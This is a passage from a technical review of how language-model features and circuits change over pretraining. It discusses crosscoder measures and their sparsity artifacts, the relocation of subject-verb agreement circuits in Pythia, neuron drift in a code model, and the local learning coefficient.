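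The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, which pushes weak vectors toward zero and makes features that belong to one checkpoint easier to spot. For example, if the lengths are 1 and 0.1, the shorter vector adds 0.1 to the total. If the penalty instead treated the two as one long vector, the total would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and the shorter vector would add only 0.005.

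### Relative decoder norm and relative indirect effect

The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors at two checkpoints:

‖dᵢ(2)‖ / (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖).

A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the second, and a value near 0.5 means the two share it. The measure doesn't involve a task, so a feature can have a long decoder vector at a checkpoint and still have no influence on which verb the model chooses.

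Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore proposed a second measure that depends on a task. For a prompt with one right and one wrong next token, let

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right).

A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the value of m after setting the feature's strength to zero, minus its value before. Suppose the right verb has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, and removing the feature makes both 0.4. Then m rises from −1.10 to 0, and the indirect effect is 1.10. A positive effect means that the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint t is

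|IEᵢ(t)| / Σₛ |IEᵢ(s)|,

where the sum covers all the checkpoints in the crosscoder.

Ablating thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients at ten points between a feature's original strength and zero. For a small change, the effect is approximately −fᵢ(g(t)·dᵢ(t)), where g(t) is the gradient of m with respect to the activation. On a given token, the strength fᵢ is the same at every checkpoint, so the effect can differ between checkpoints only because the decoder vector differs or because the rest of the model responds differently to it.

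### Agreement features in three models

Bayazit and colleagues studied three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B from an earlier generation of Ai2's series, and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in agreement accuracy and changes in the similarity of middle-layer activations. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50 percent at 128 million tokens to above 90 percent at 4 billion, so they selected those two checkpoints, one in between at 1 billion, and the final one at 286 billion. In OLMo, accuracy mostly leveled off after 33 billion tokens, but activations kept changing until training ended at about 3 trillion.

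Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and trained on 400 million tokens sampled from its model's pretraining data, or from a similar mixture of languages for BLOOM. To check the reconstructions, the researchers inserted them into each model and measured how much the prediction loss rose:

| Model and layer | Checkpoints (billion tokens) | Rise in loss at each | Features never active |
|---|---|---|---|
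| Pythia-1B, 8 of 16 | 1, 4, 286 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 | 19 |
| OLMo-1B, 8 of 16 | 4, 33, 3,048 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 | 101 |
| BLOOM-1B, 12 of 24 | 6, 55, 341 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 | 19 |

The low figures for early checkpoints overstate the crosscoder's accuracy there. As Bayazit and colleagues note, an early model already predicts badly, so distorting its activations does less harm. At Pythia's final checkpoint, a rise of 0.54 means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 42 percent. The crosscoder therefore misses much of what the finished model uses.

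They also tested both relative measures against direct ablation. For each kind of agreement sentence, they removed the ten features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of the damage had an average rank correlation with relative indirect effect of 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. Its average rank correlation with relative decoder norm was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. This is good evidence that the gradient estimates are accurate for the strongest features. It doesn't independently confirm what the features mean, because the estimate and the ablation measure the same quantity.

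The authors labeled features by reading the training texts that activated them most, without seeing the relative effects. Some of Pythia's features were:

| Feature | Effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
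| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Line breaks | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detecting particular words and word endings to detecting grammatical categories, and that this continues after accuracy has leveled off. The table broadly supports this conclusion, except in the last row. Several of the features that matter most at the end of training detect line breaks or first names, and others have no clear meaning. OLMo's final checkpoint also has several line-break features.

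In BLOOM, many early features responded to one language, while some later ones responded to several. One later feature detected relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. English and French also shared more of their ten most important agreement features at the final checkpoint. At least seven features specific to that checkpoint appear in both languages' lists, but two of them detect punctuation or brackets and the other five have no label, so the lists give little reason to attribute the increase to shared grammar.

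### The dip in the "woman" feature

One of Pythia's features detects the singular noun "woman". Its relative effects are 0.55 at 1 billion tokens, 0.10 at 4 billion and 0.34 at 286 billion. The feature seems to matter early, lose most of its effect just as the model becomes good at agreement, and then partly regain it.

The model may have stopped using the feature for a while. It could still choose the right verb if it treated the singular as the default and responded only to signs of a plural. Another feature may also have taken over, such as a general one for singular nouns. Or the dip may be an estimation error, since the estimates average over many prompts, while a feature for one word depends on the few that contain it. The effect may also have changed sign, which the formula would not show because it uses absolute values. Effects of 1.1, 0.2 and −0.68 would give almost the same three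 shares, but the feature would have gone from helping to hurting.

These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Real disuse | Remove all decodable information about "woman", not just one feature | Little damage at 4 billion tokens, more before and after |
| Another feature took over | Ablate the feature together with others active on "woman" | The joint effect stays large at 4 billion tokens |
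| Estimation error | Use exact ablation, new prompts, other crosscoder seeds and neighboring checkpoints | The dip shrinks or disappears |
| Change of sign | Compare the effects before taking absolute values | The first and last effects have opposite signs |

Bayazit and colleagues did not run these tests on the feature, but their crosscoders for pairs of checkpoints provide a partial check. The crosscoder for 1 and 4 billion tokens also has a "woman" feature, with a share of 0.28 at the later checkpoint. The original figures imply a share of 0.10 / (0.55 + 0.10), or 0.15, for the same pair. The drop therefore appears in two separately trained crosscoders, though it is smaller in the pairwise one. The recovery has less support, because the most important features in the crosscoder for 4 and 286 billion tokens do not include a "woman" feature.

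A feature for "man" dips even more sharply, with relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Seeing the dip in two features makes it less likely to be a chance error in one, but both features come from the same crosscoder and may share its errors.

### Following features through 32 checkpoints

Three checkpoints can't show whether a feature changed gradually or suddenly. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Their largest dictionaries had 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

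The crosscoder features fell into two main groups. Some existed in the randomly initialized network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models had mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur.

Most features in the second group lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, this means they lasted almost to the end. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and never disappears is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 percent.

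Ge and colleagues also report that more complex features tend to peak later. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and the ratings had a weak correlation of 0.31 with peak time, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The larger model provides clearer examples. Its features that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that detect a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

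Feature directions turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost perpendicular to where they had been, and turned more slowly after that. As with the drifting SAE features, a general rotation could explain part of this.

To see which features produce subject-verb agreement, they used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" or the point where they end. Three of these later features each had the largest effect on the verb at different points in training. Throughout training, removing a few dozen top features was enough to disrupt agreement, and keeping them was enough to restore it. So features can take over from one another while a model performs the same task, which makes a similar explanation for the "woman" feature plausible.

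But the crosscoder can also produce an apparent handover. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long repeated passages, each at a different period of training. They searched for similar features in crosscoders of different sizes and found three in the smallest dictionary and eight in the largest. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of them. The larger dictionaries had divided one lasting concept into several features that seemed to appear and vanish. Ge and colleagues suggest that the texts activating the concept changed slightly during training, which would make the division partly real. Two of the three features that took turns in the agreement task detect the ends of phrases, so they could be a similar case.

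### How shared features can look new

When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model and those shared by both. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of these had no obvious meaning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that model-specific features tend to be active on many tokens and to mix unrelated meanings.

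Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how the sparsity penalty can produce false model-specific features in two ways. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes an amount s to the activation at one checkpoint, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount x. Minimizing

(s − x)² + λx

gives x = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a contribution of 5 becomes 4, but a contribution of 0.8 becomes 0. The concept is present at both checkpoints, yet the feature seems to belong to only one.

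In the second case, latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate features for a concept that both checkpoints share. Suppose the concept has strength 3 and decoder vectors of length 1 at both checkpoints. A single shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1)λ = 6λ. Two features, each with a decoder vector at only one checkpoint, have penalties of 3λ each, also 6λ in total. The reconstruction is identical, so the training loss is the same either way. When the crosscoder learns the two separate features, one seems to vanish between checkpoints while the other seems to appear.

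Relative indirect effect does not solve this problem. If the penalty shrinks a decoder vector to zero, removing the feature has no effect at that checkpoint, so the relative effect is also zero. Shrinkage at 4 billion tokens could therefore also explain the dip in the "woman" feature.

Minder and colleagues propose two corrections. **Latent scaling** tests whether a feature that seems specific to the chat model also helps to explain the base model's activations. It finds the multiplier β that minimizes

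Σ ‖βfᵢdᵢ(chat) − h(base)‖²

over many tokens, does the same for the chat model's activations, and divides the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the reconstruction and to the reconstruction error shows which of the two artifacts occurred.

**BatchTopK** instead changes the training by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. One shared feature counts less toward that number than two separate ones.

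Minder and colleagues tested both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. The crosscoder with the usual penalty produced 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but most failed the latent scaling test. With BatchTopK, most passed. The researchers then added these seemingly chat-specific features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's upper layers. For BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of the answer, while the other half closed 6 percent. With the usual penalty, latent scaling identified the more important features, but relative decoder norm did not.

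The BatchTopK features included several for refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes. This is one of the few crosscoder findings about a disposition, but it compares only two models, so it can't show when in post-training the features formed.

Neither Bayazit and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues used these corrections on their pretraining checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues used the usual penalty, with the same dictionary size, penalty weight and learning rate as *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which is apparently one of the projects in which Minder and colleagues found the same artifacts.

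Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong features. It still has a separate term for each checkpoint, so splitting a concept into separate features for different periods of training adds no penalty, though it uses more space in the dictionary. That fits their finding that larger dictionaries split the repeated-text concept more often. They also compared decoder norms with probes trained at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.87, so a feature with a short decoder vector was usually hard for a probe to detect in the activations. If shrinkage were common, probes should often have succeeded where the decoder vector was short. The test used only their smallest dictionary.

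Both corrections would also need care on pretraining checkpoints. Latent scaling applies one model's decoder vector to the other's activations, which assumes that the two models share coordinates. Around step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues saw directions turn by almost 90 degrees, latent scaling could wrongly confirm that an old feature was new. Mapping one checkpoint's activations into the other's coordinates first might prevent this.

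BatchTopK favors features that models share. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models beats one that reduces it by 1 in a single model, because its total reduction is larger. With 32 checkpoints, a feature that reduces the error by only 0.1 at each would beat one that reduces it by 1 at three of them, so a BatchTopK crosscoder might miss short-lived features.

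### What crosscoders miss

Each of these pretraining crosscoders covers one layer. If training moves a computation from layer 7 to layer 10, a feature at layer 8 may vanish even though the model still computes the same thing. Ge and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for every layer of the smaller Pythia and saw similar patterns in most of the middle layers. In the first two layers, most features existed from the start. But features in separate crosscoders have no common numbering, so these results do not trace a feature from one layer to another.

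Some features are never active, so they take up space in the dictionary without describing anything. Bayazit and colleagues counted 425 of these in the OLMo crosscoder for the checkpoints at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. They used a limited sample of text, so some of the 425 may just be rarely active.

A larger limitation is that the features don't reconstruct all of the activations. In the comparison by Minder and colleagues, all the features together closed 59 percent of the gap between the base and chat models over full answers, and the reconstruction error alone closed slightly more. A change missing from the feature list may still matter for behavior. A crosscoder trained with another seed may also divide the same activations into different features, as happens with SAEs.

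A crosscoder also gives each shared feature a single strength per token across the models it compares, which hides changes in when the feature is active. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active on different texts.

A persistent feature also doesn't show that the model still computes it in the same way. If training replaced the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun with the rule that it agrees with its subject, the crosscoder might represent both with one feature, because the two rules give the same verb form in most sentences. The neurons that produce the feature could also change while it stays active on the same texts. To detect either change, researchers have to trace the components that produce the feature at each checkpoint and test them on sentences where the two rules give different verb forms.

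## Does the implementation keep changing after the behavior has settled?

At each checkpoint, researchers use a fast attribution method to find heads and neurons that may produce the behavior. They then intervene on those components to test whether the behavior depends on them.

### Finding components and testing them

Yao and colleagues followed subject-verb agreement in this way through eleven Pythia runs. In each pair of test sentences, one is the base ("The key to the cabinet") and the other is the source ("The keys to the cabinet"). They measure the model's behavior by the agreement gap G, which is the average over many pairs of

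log p(verb that fits the base) − log p(verb that fits the source).

A model that has learned agreement has a positive gap on base sentences and a negative gap on source sentences.

To propose candidates, they multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the gap with respect to that activation. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.1 scores 0.2, which estimates how much it adds to the gap. They then test a set of components C in two ways. Replacing the activations of C with their averages gives its necessity:

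(G(base) − G(C averaged)) / G(base).

Replacing them with the activations from the source sentence gives its sufficiency:

(G(base) − G(C swapped)) / (G(base) − G(source)).

If necessity is 100 percent, removing C eliminates the model's preference for the right verb. If sufficiency is 100 percent, swapping C alone changes the verb as much as swapping the subject does.

The circuit for the final checkpoint of pythia-1b has 18 neurons and one attention head, and was built partly by hand. The gap is 3.48 on base sentences and −3.48 on source sentences. Averaging the circuit's activations lowers the gap to 0.76, so its necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78 percent. Swapping them lowers it to −2.29, so its sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83 percent. The circuit had similar effects on sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed when an adverb came just before the verb.

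These measures don't work before a model has learned the task, because both divide by a gap that is then close to zero. They also need a random control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in late checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing the top 10 percent of components for a multiple-choice task did no more damage than removing random ones. That model has only 272 components at the level the paper used, so removing even a few at random matters. The problem is probably less serious for Yao and colleagues' neurons, because removing a random few dozen of the 131,000 in pythia-1b should have almost no effect.

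### Agreement moves to a new head

Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training. Its accuracy was 99 percent at step 2,000 and 95 percent at the end. The table shows how the responsible components changed in between. L15H7 is head 7 in layer 15, the last layer. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency. The last column gives the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject that together reach 50 percent on both measures.

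| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

The neuron counts are approximate, because Yao and colleagues tested only sets whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them. The fall from 555 to a few dozen is much too large to be an artifact of that interpolation. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that the circuit for another task also shrank, from 24 components to 13.

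Many of the neurons stayed the same while the leading head changed. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. To find out which head a neuron feeds, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's activation, then repeated the swap while blocking its effect on one head. Any part of the effect that disappears must pass through that head. The neurons acted mostly through L15H7 early in training, later through both L15H7 and L13H7, and by the end mostly through L13H7.

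The model kept many of the neurons that register the subject's number, but a different head now carries that information to the verb. There were also two smaller changes. The early heads read the number almost entirely from the subject, while L13H7 also reads it from the preposition, with about half the effect. And because Pythia models compute a layer's attention and MLP in parallel, the output of a head in the last layer goes straight to the final scores. L13H7 is two layers earlier, so neurons in layers 14 and 15 can process its output, and eight of them are in the final circuit. If these count as new steps, the algorithm changed slightly too.

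### Ten smaller runs

The same study covers ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia that differ in their random seed. The three most important heads at step 2,000 were never exactly the same three at the end. But the single most important head stayed the same in four of the ten runs, so a change of leading head is common but not universal. These runs show the range of outcomes:

| Run | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, end | Neurons needed at steps 2,000, 18,000 and 143,000 |
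|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | L19H15 | L19H15 | 462, 22, 6 |
| Seed 5 | L20H15 | L20H15 | 477, 178, 29 |
| Seed 8 | L22H7 | L16H13 | 467, 14, 14 |
| Seed 9 | L23H1 | L16H14 | 472, 24, 58 |
| Seed 3 (outlier) | L23H11 | L23H0 | 491, 14, 30 |
| Seed 4 (outlier) | L17H8 | L22H6 | 446, 160, 255 |

Seeds 3 and 4 are the two runs that *PolyPythias* identified as outliers, and both had sudden jumps in loss. In the other eight runs, nearly all the neurons in the smaller of the last two sets were also in the larger one. In seed 3, none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were in the final set, and in seed 4 only 1 of 35 was.

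Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree after its jump at about step 123,000, then relearned it. After seed 3's jump at about step 83,000, a completely different set of neurons took over the task, but agreement accuracy did not suffer. The implementation had at least moved, and an accuracy test would have missed the change. It is unknown whether the new neurons carry out the same algorithm, because Yao and colleagues analyzed the full circuit only in pythia-1b.

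### Neurons that never settle in a code model

In neuroscience, representational drift means that different brain cells come to carry the same information while the animal's behavior stays the same. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for something similar in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The study covers 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the function "len", at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens, a period in which the learning rate stayed constant.

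For each construct, Wilam generated prompts that use it and others that contain the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. The construct's carriers are the 7,373 MLP neurons (5 percent of the model's total) whose activations differ most between the two sets. Wilam also generated a second version of each set with different surrounding code. At a single checkpoint, the carriers found with the two versions overlapped by 84 percent, so a turnover of 16 percent could come from the prompts alone. Wilam subtracted this noise from the turnover between checkpoints.

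The grammar of some constructs determines what comes next. Python requires a colon after "for x in y", for example. This let Wilam measure the loss for 16 of the constructs, in 24 series. By 84 billion tokens, or 4 percent of training, the loss had mostly stopped improving. From then on, it stayed flat in 20 series and rose in four.

The carrier neurons kept changing. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, turnover beyond the noise fell from 0.40 at 84 billion tokens to 0.30 near the end, which is still about twice the noise. None of the 169 sets settled, although Wilam had predicted before the analysis that most would. Stricter cutoffs for counting a neuron as a carrier gave the same result.

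Wilam also removed each construct's current carriers and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size. The extra loss was 0.06 at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. Wilam concludes that the model's reliance on its current carriers grows throughout training. The increase from 84 billion tokens to the end is uncertain, because the confidence intervals at those two points (0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70) overlap almost completely.

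Much of the function moved to other neurons after 84 billion tokens, though the old ones may still have contributed a little. Wilam took the sets of carriers from that point in training and removed them from the final model, where only 14 percent of them were still carriers. Removing the old carriers raised the loss by 0.14 more than removing random neurons (interval −0.01 to 0.42). Removing the current carriers raised it by 0.28 more than removing the old ones (interval 0.11 to 0.77). If a small, stable core of neurons had performed the whole function throughout, both sets would have contained it, and removing either would have done similar damage.

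### Could the study have missed a settling?

To check that the method could have detected a set that settled, Wilam altered the measured turnover curves so that the carriers stopped changing at a known point in training, then applied the same detection rule. The rule produced no false detections on the unaltered curves. It detected more than 99 percent of abrupt settlings at all five points tested, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected more than 99 percent of gradual settlings up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later, so a gradual settling late in training remains possible.

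Wilam corrected the detection rule after seeing the data. Under the original rule, twelve constructs seemed to settle at about 1.5 trillion tokens. But turnover is lower between checkpoints that are closer together, and near the end of training only nearby checkpoints were available for comparison.

Neurons returned to the set they had left after 57 percent of about 18 million departures. By comparison, 17 percent of other neurons outside the set at the same time went on to join it. The typical absence lasted 10,000 steps. No earlier set reassembled as a whole, however. Wilam interprets this to mean that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and that training uses a changing sample of them.

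The cause is still unknown. One theory is that random noise in training keeps moving the weights in directions that don't affect the loss, and that this drift is slower for inputs the model sees often. But constructs that are common in Python code did not change more slowly. In the one layer Wilam measured, the weights also moved less than they would in a free random walk, and the gap grew as training went on. Wilam favors the explanation that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that noise moves the model among them.

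This study mainly supports relocation. An exact rotation of the residual stream can't explain the turnover, because it leaves every neuron's activation unchanged. Replacement is still possible, because Wilam did not identify the algorithm the carriers implement. The results come from a single training run.

### Heads that recall earlier text

An induction head helps a model continue repeated text. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for these heads at up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions.

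Xu compared the first set of induction heads in each model with the final set by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. These sets contain only a few heads, so adding or losing one changes the result a lot. OLMo kept its one early induction head and gained two more, which is enough to give 0.33. In the other two models, strong early heads lost the induction pattern. The two strongest in OLMoE at first attended to B more than 150 times as strongly as to other positions, but later at most three times as strongly.

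Whether an early head still mattered at the end of training depended on its new role. Three early heads in Pythia became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Removing them lowered accuracy on a test with random tokens by 10.2 percentage points early in training but had no effect at the end. One of the strongest early heads in OLMoE instead began attending to earlier copies of the current token, the step that locates the first "A". Removing it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, far more than removing random heads in the same layer. So that head had moved to a different step of the same computation, and Xu's attention criterion no longer detected it.

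These results support relocation, but the behavior on this test also changed. Final accuracy was only about 4 to 5 percent, but it must once have been above 10 percent, given the early drop of 10.2 points. Some heads may therefore have left the circuit because the models got worse at continuing random sequences, which rarely occur in real text.

Induction heads can also stay in place. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), describes a 124-million-parameter model in which the same five induction heads remained through 8,000 further steps of training on a new dataset. This period was much shorter than in the larger models.

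### Component roles for facts

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced which components contribute when OLMo-7B completes facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They used 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, plus the final model. Accuracy first reached 80 percent at 104 billion tokens for facts about places and at 293 billion for people's names.

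The number of contributing heads rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. Heads that contribute to almost any text were stable, with a 95 percent chance of keeping that role from one checkpoint to the next. For heads that contribute only to particular answers, the chance was 48 percent. At the second-to-last checkpoint, the overlap between these answer-specific heads and those in the final model was only 0.2. The two checkpoints are almost 1.9 trillion tokens apart, which makes the low overlap less surprising.

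The MLPs seemed steadier. But Hakimi and colleagues treat each layer's MLP as one unit, and they acknowledge that neurons inside it could change places without affecting the result. They also assign roles by estimating contributions, without ablation tests. A head whose contribution falls slightly below the cutoff counts as having lost its role, even if it works as before. The results could therefore reflect either relocation or a small shift in how much each head contributes.

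### An early mistake that the final circuit does not explain

The right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that Pythia models go through a phase of preferring "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32 percent of the time, although its general ability to predict text was improving. Nine further runs at that size all went through the same phase.

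The researchers found attention heads that contributed to the mistake. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name shifted the model toward the right answer. To test whether the heads copy a name, the researchers replaced the information the heads read at the first "John" with that of another name. The heads then promoted the other name.

In the finished model, another head attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. At step 2,000, the head gave less than 1 percent of its attention to that position. This rose to 85 percent a thousand steps later and 93 percent by the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged, accuracy rose from 32 to 69 percent. The change also closed 35 percent of the gap to the finished model in the difference between the two names' scores.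 In the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, the same procedure closed 68 and 41 percent of that gap, respectively. These figures may underestimate the head's importance, because a transplanted head has to work with the early model's coordinates.

None of the four cases strictly applies, because the behavior changed. The models seem to have added a step that suppresses the repeated name, which is closer to a change of algorithm than to a relocation. Someone who studied only the finished model would find a circuit that produces the right answer but not learn why the earlier model was wrong. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 runs and in OLMo, where information that hurt the answer early in training helped later, but did not establish that the same mechanism was responsible.

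### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges and colleagues studied the same task with the names and the drink, but only after all the types of head in the final circuit had appeared. They emphasize stability. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one head began copying the right name to the output after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads compensated, and performance remained steady.

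To test whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers identified three steps in the one the model used at the end of training. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from that name. A third group then raises the score of the right name or lowers the score of the repeated one. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads of each type again and ablated their effect on the next step. They divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating everything that could influence that step. This ratio was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step, and it did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles.

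This is the strongest evidence for relocation among these studies, because the study tested the steps as well as the components. Still, a share of 50 percent means that other routes may also contribute. The test is also based on head types already known from the final circuit, so it would detect the old algorithm declining more readily than a new one growing beside it. Tigges and colleagues tested the steps only on this task and caution that more complex tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

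Their conclusion is compatible with that of Yao and colleagues, and the difference matters mainly in practice. A finding such as "the model suppresses the repeated name" may hold for most of training, but one that names a particular head may soon be out of date.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether further training has changed a model's mechanism or only moved it to different components. It compares the circuits found before and after the further training, and compares circuits found at a single checkpoint from different samples of data. If the components changed but the circuits from different samples agree closely, the paper classifies the mechanism as intact but moved. However, that agreement only shows that the search finds a consistent circuit, so a new algorithm with a well-defined circuit would pass the same test.

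### Do persistent features and changing neurons conflict?

A feature can persist while the neurons behind it change, so Wilam's changing neurons need not contradict the crosscoder studies, in which many features lasted almost to the end of training. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the strength of a "plural" feature, for a total of 10. If 40 of them stop and 40 others start adding 0.1 each, the total is still 10. Later layers receive the same signal, and a crosscoder finds the same feature.

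Wilam argues that the findings fit together in this way. A linear probe on the activations still detected the constructs almost perfectly at each trained checkpoint where Wilam tried it, as expected if the signal persists. No study here has tested the idea directly. To do so, researchers would have to take a persistent feature, find the neurons that produce it at each checkpoint, and compare their turnover with the noise.

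Wilam's results are harder to reconcile with the stable neurons that Yao and colleagues found, because both studies follow individual neurons. But Yao and colleagues choose a few dozen neurons that have the largest effect on the verb, while Wilam chooses thousands that respond most to a construct. Neurons with large effects may be more stable than those that merely respond. The learning rates also differed, falling over time in Pythia and staying constant in OpenCoder. In a separate branch of OpenCoder's training with a falling rate, turnover slowed for all 169 constructs, but the training data changed at the same time, so the cause is unclear. Applying both selection methods to the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of neurons.

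### Refusal circuits during safety training

The behaviors in these studies involve grammar, code syntax, repeated text, names and facts, and none is a safety disposition. In these areas the right answer is clear, and the model's behavior settles early enough for researchers to look for later internal changes.

The closest counterpart is *SafeEvo* (2026), which followed refusal in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model while supervised fine-tuning taught it to refuse harmful requests. The paper reports that the refusal circuit's components changed gradually between consecutive checkpoints, and that a single checkpoint can have several different refusal circuits. Some of the apparent change may therefore come from the search finding a different circuit each time, so the overlap between checkpoints needs to be compared with the overlap between repeated searches at one checkpoint. Because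 the model was still learning to refuse, the result doesn't show whether the mechanism keeps changing once refusal has settled.

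## Can the local learning coefficient show where training stages begin and end?

Tracing a circuit at every checkpoint takes a lot of work, and researchers have to choose a behavior first. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how quickly the loss rises around the current weights, requires neither a circuit nor a chosen behavior. Researchers plot it over training, divide the curve into stages, and then use other measurements to find out what changed during each stage.

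### The volume of nearby weights

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss has a minimum of zero at w = 0. If the loss is w², it is below a small amount ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent of ε, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first interval shrinks 100-fold and the second only 10-fold.

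With more weights, the interval becomes a volume, which near a minimum shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (The full formula can also include a power of log(1/ε).) A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. For the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, the LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The contributions add up like this only if the weights affect the loss separately. With the loss (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the two weights together have an LLC of only 1/2. A low LLC means that the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss, and researchers therefore also treat the LLC as a measure of complexity.

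The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is a more familiar tool that measures curvature. The loss 100w² curves 100 times as sharply as w², but its LLC is still 1/2 because the interval is a tenth as long at every ε. The Hessian doesn't distinguish w⁴ at zero from a weight that does nothing, since both second derivatives are 0, but their LLCs differ (1/4 and 0).

### Estimating the coefficient

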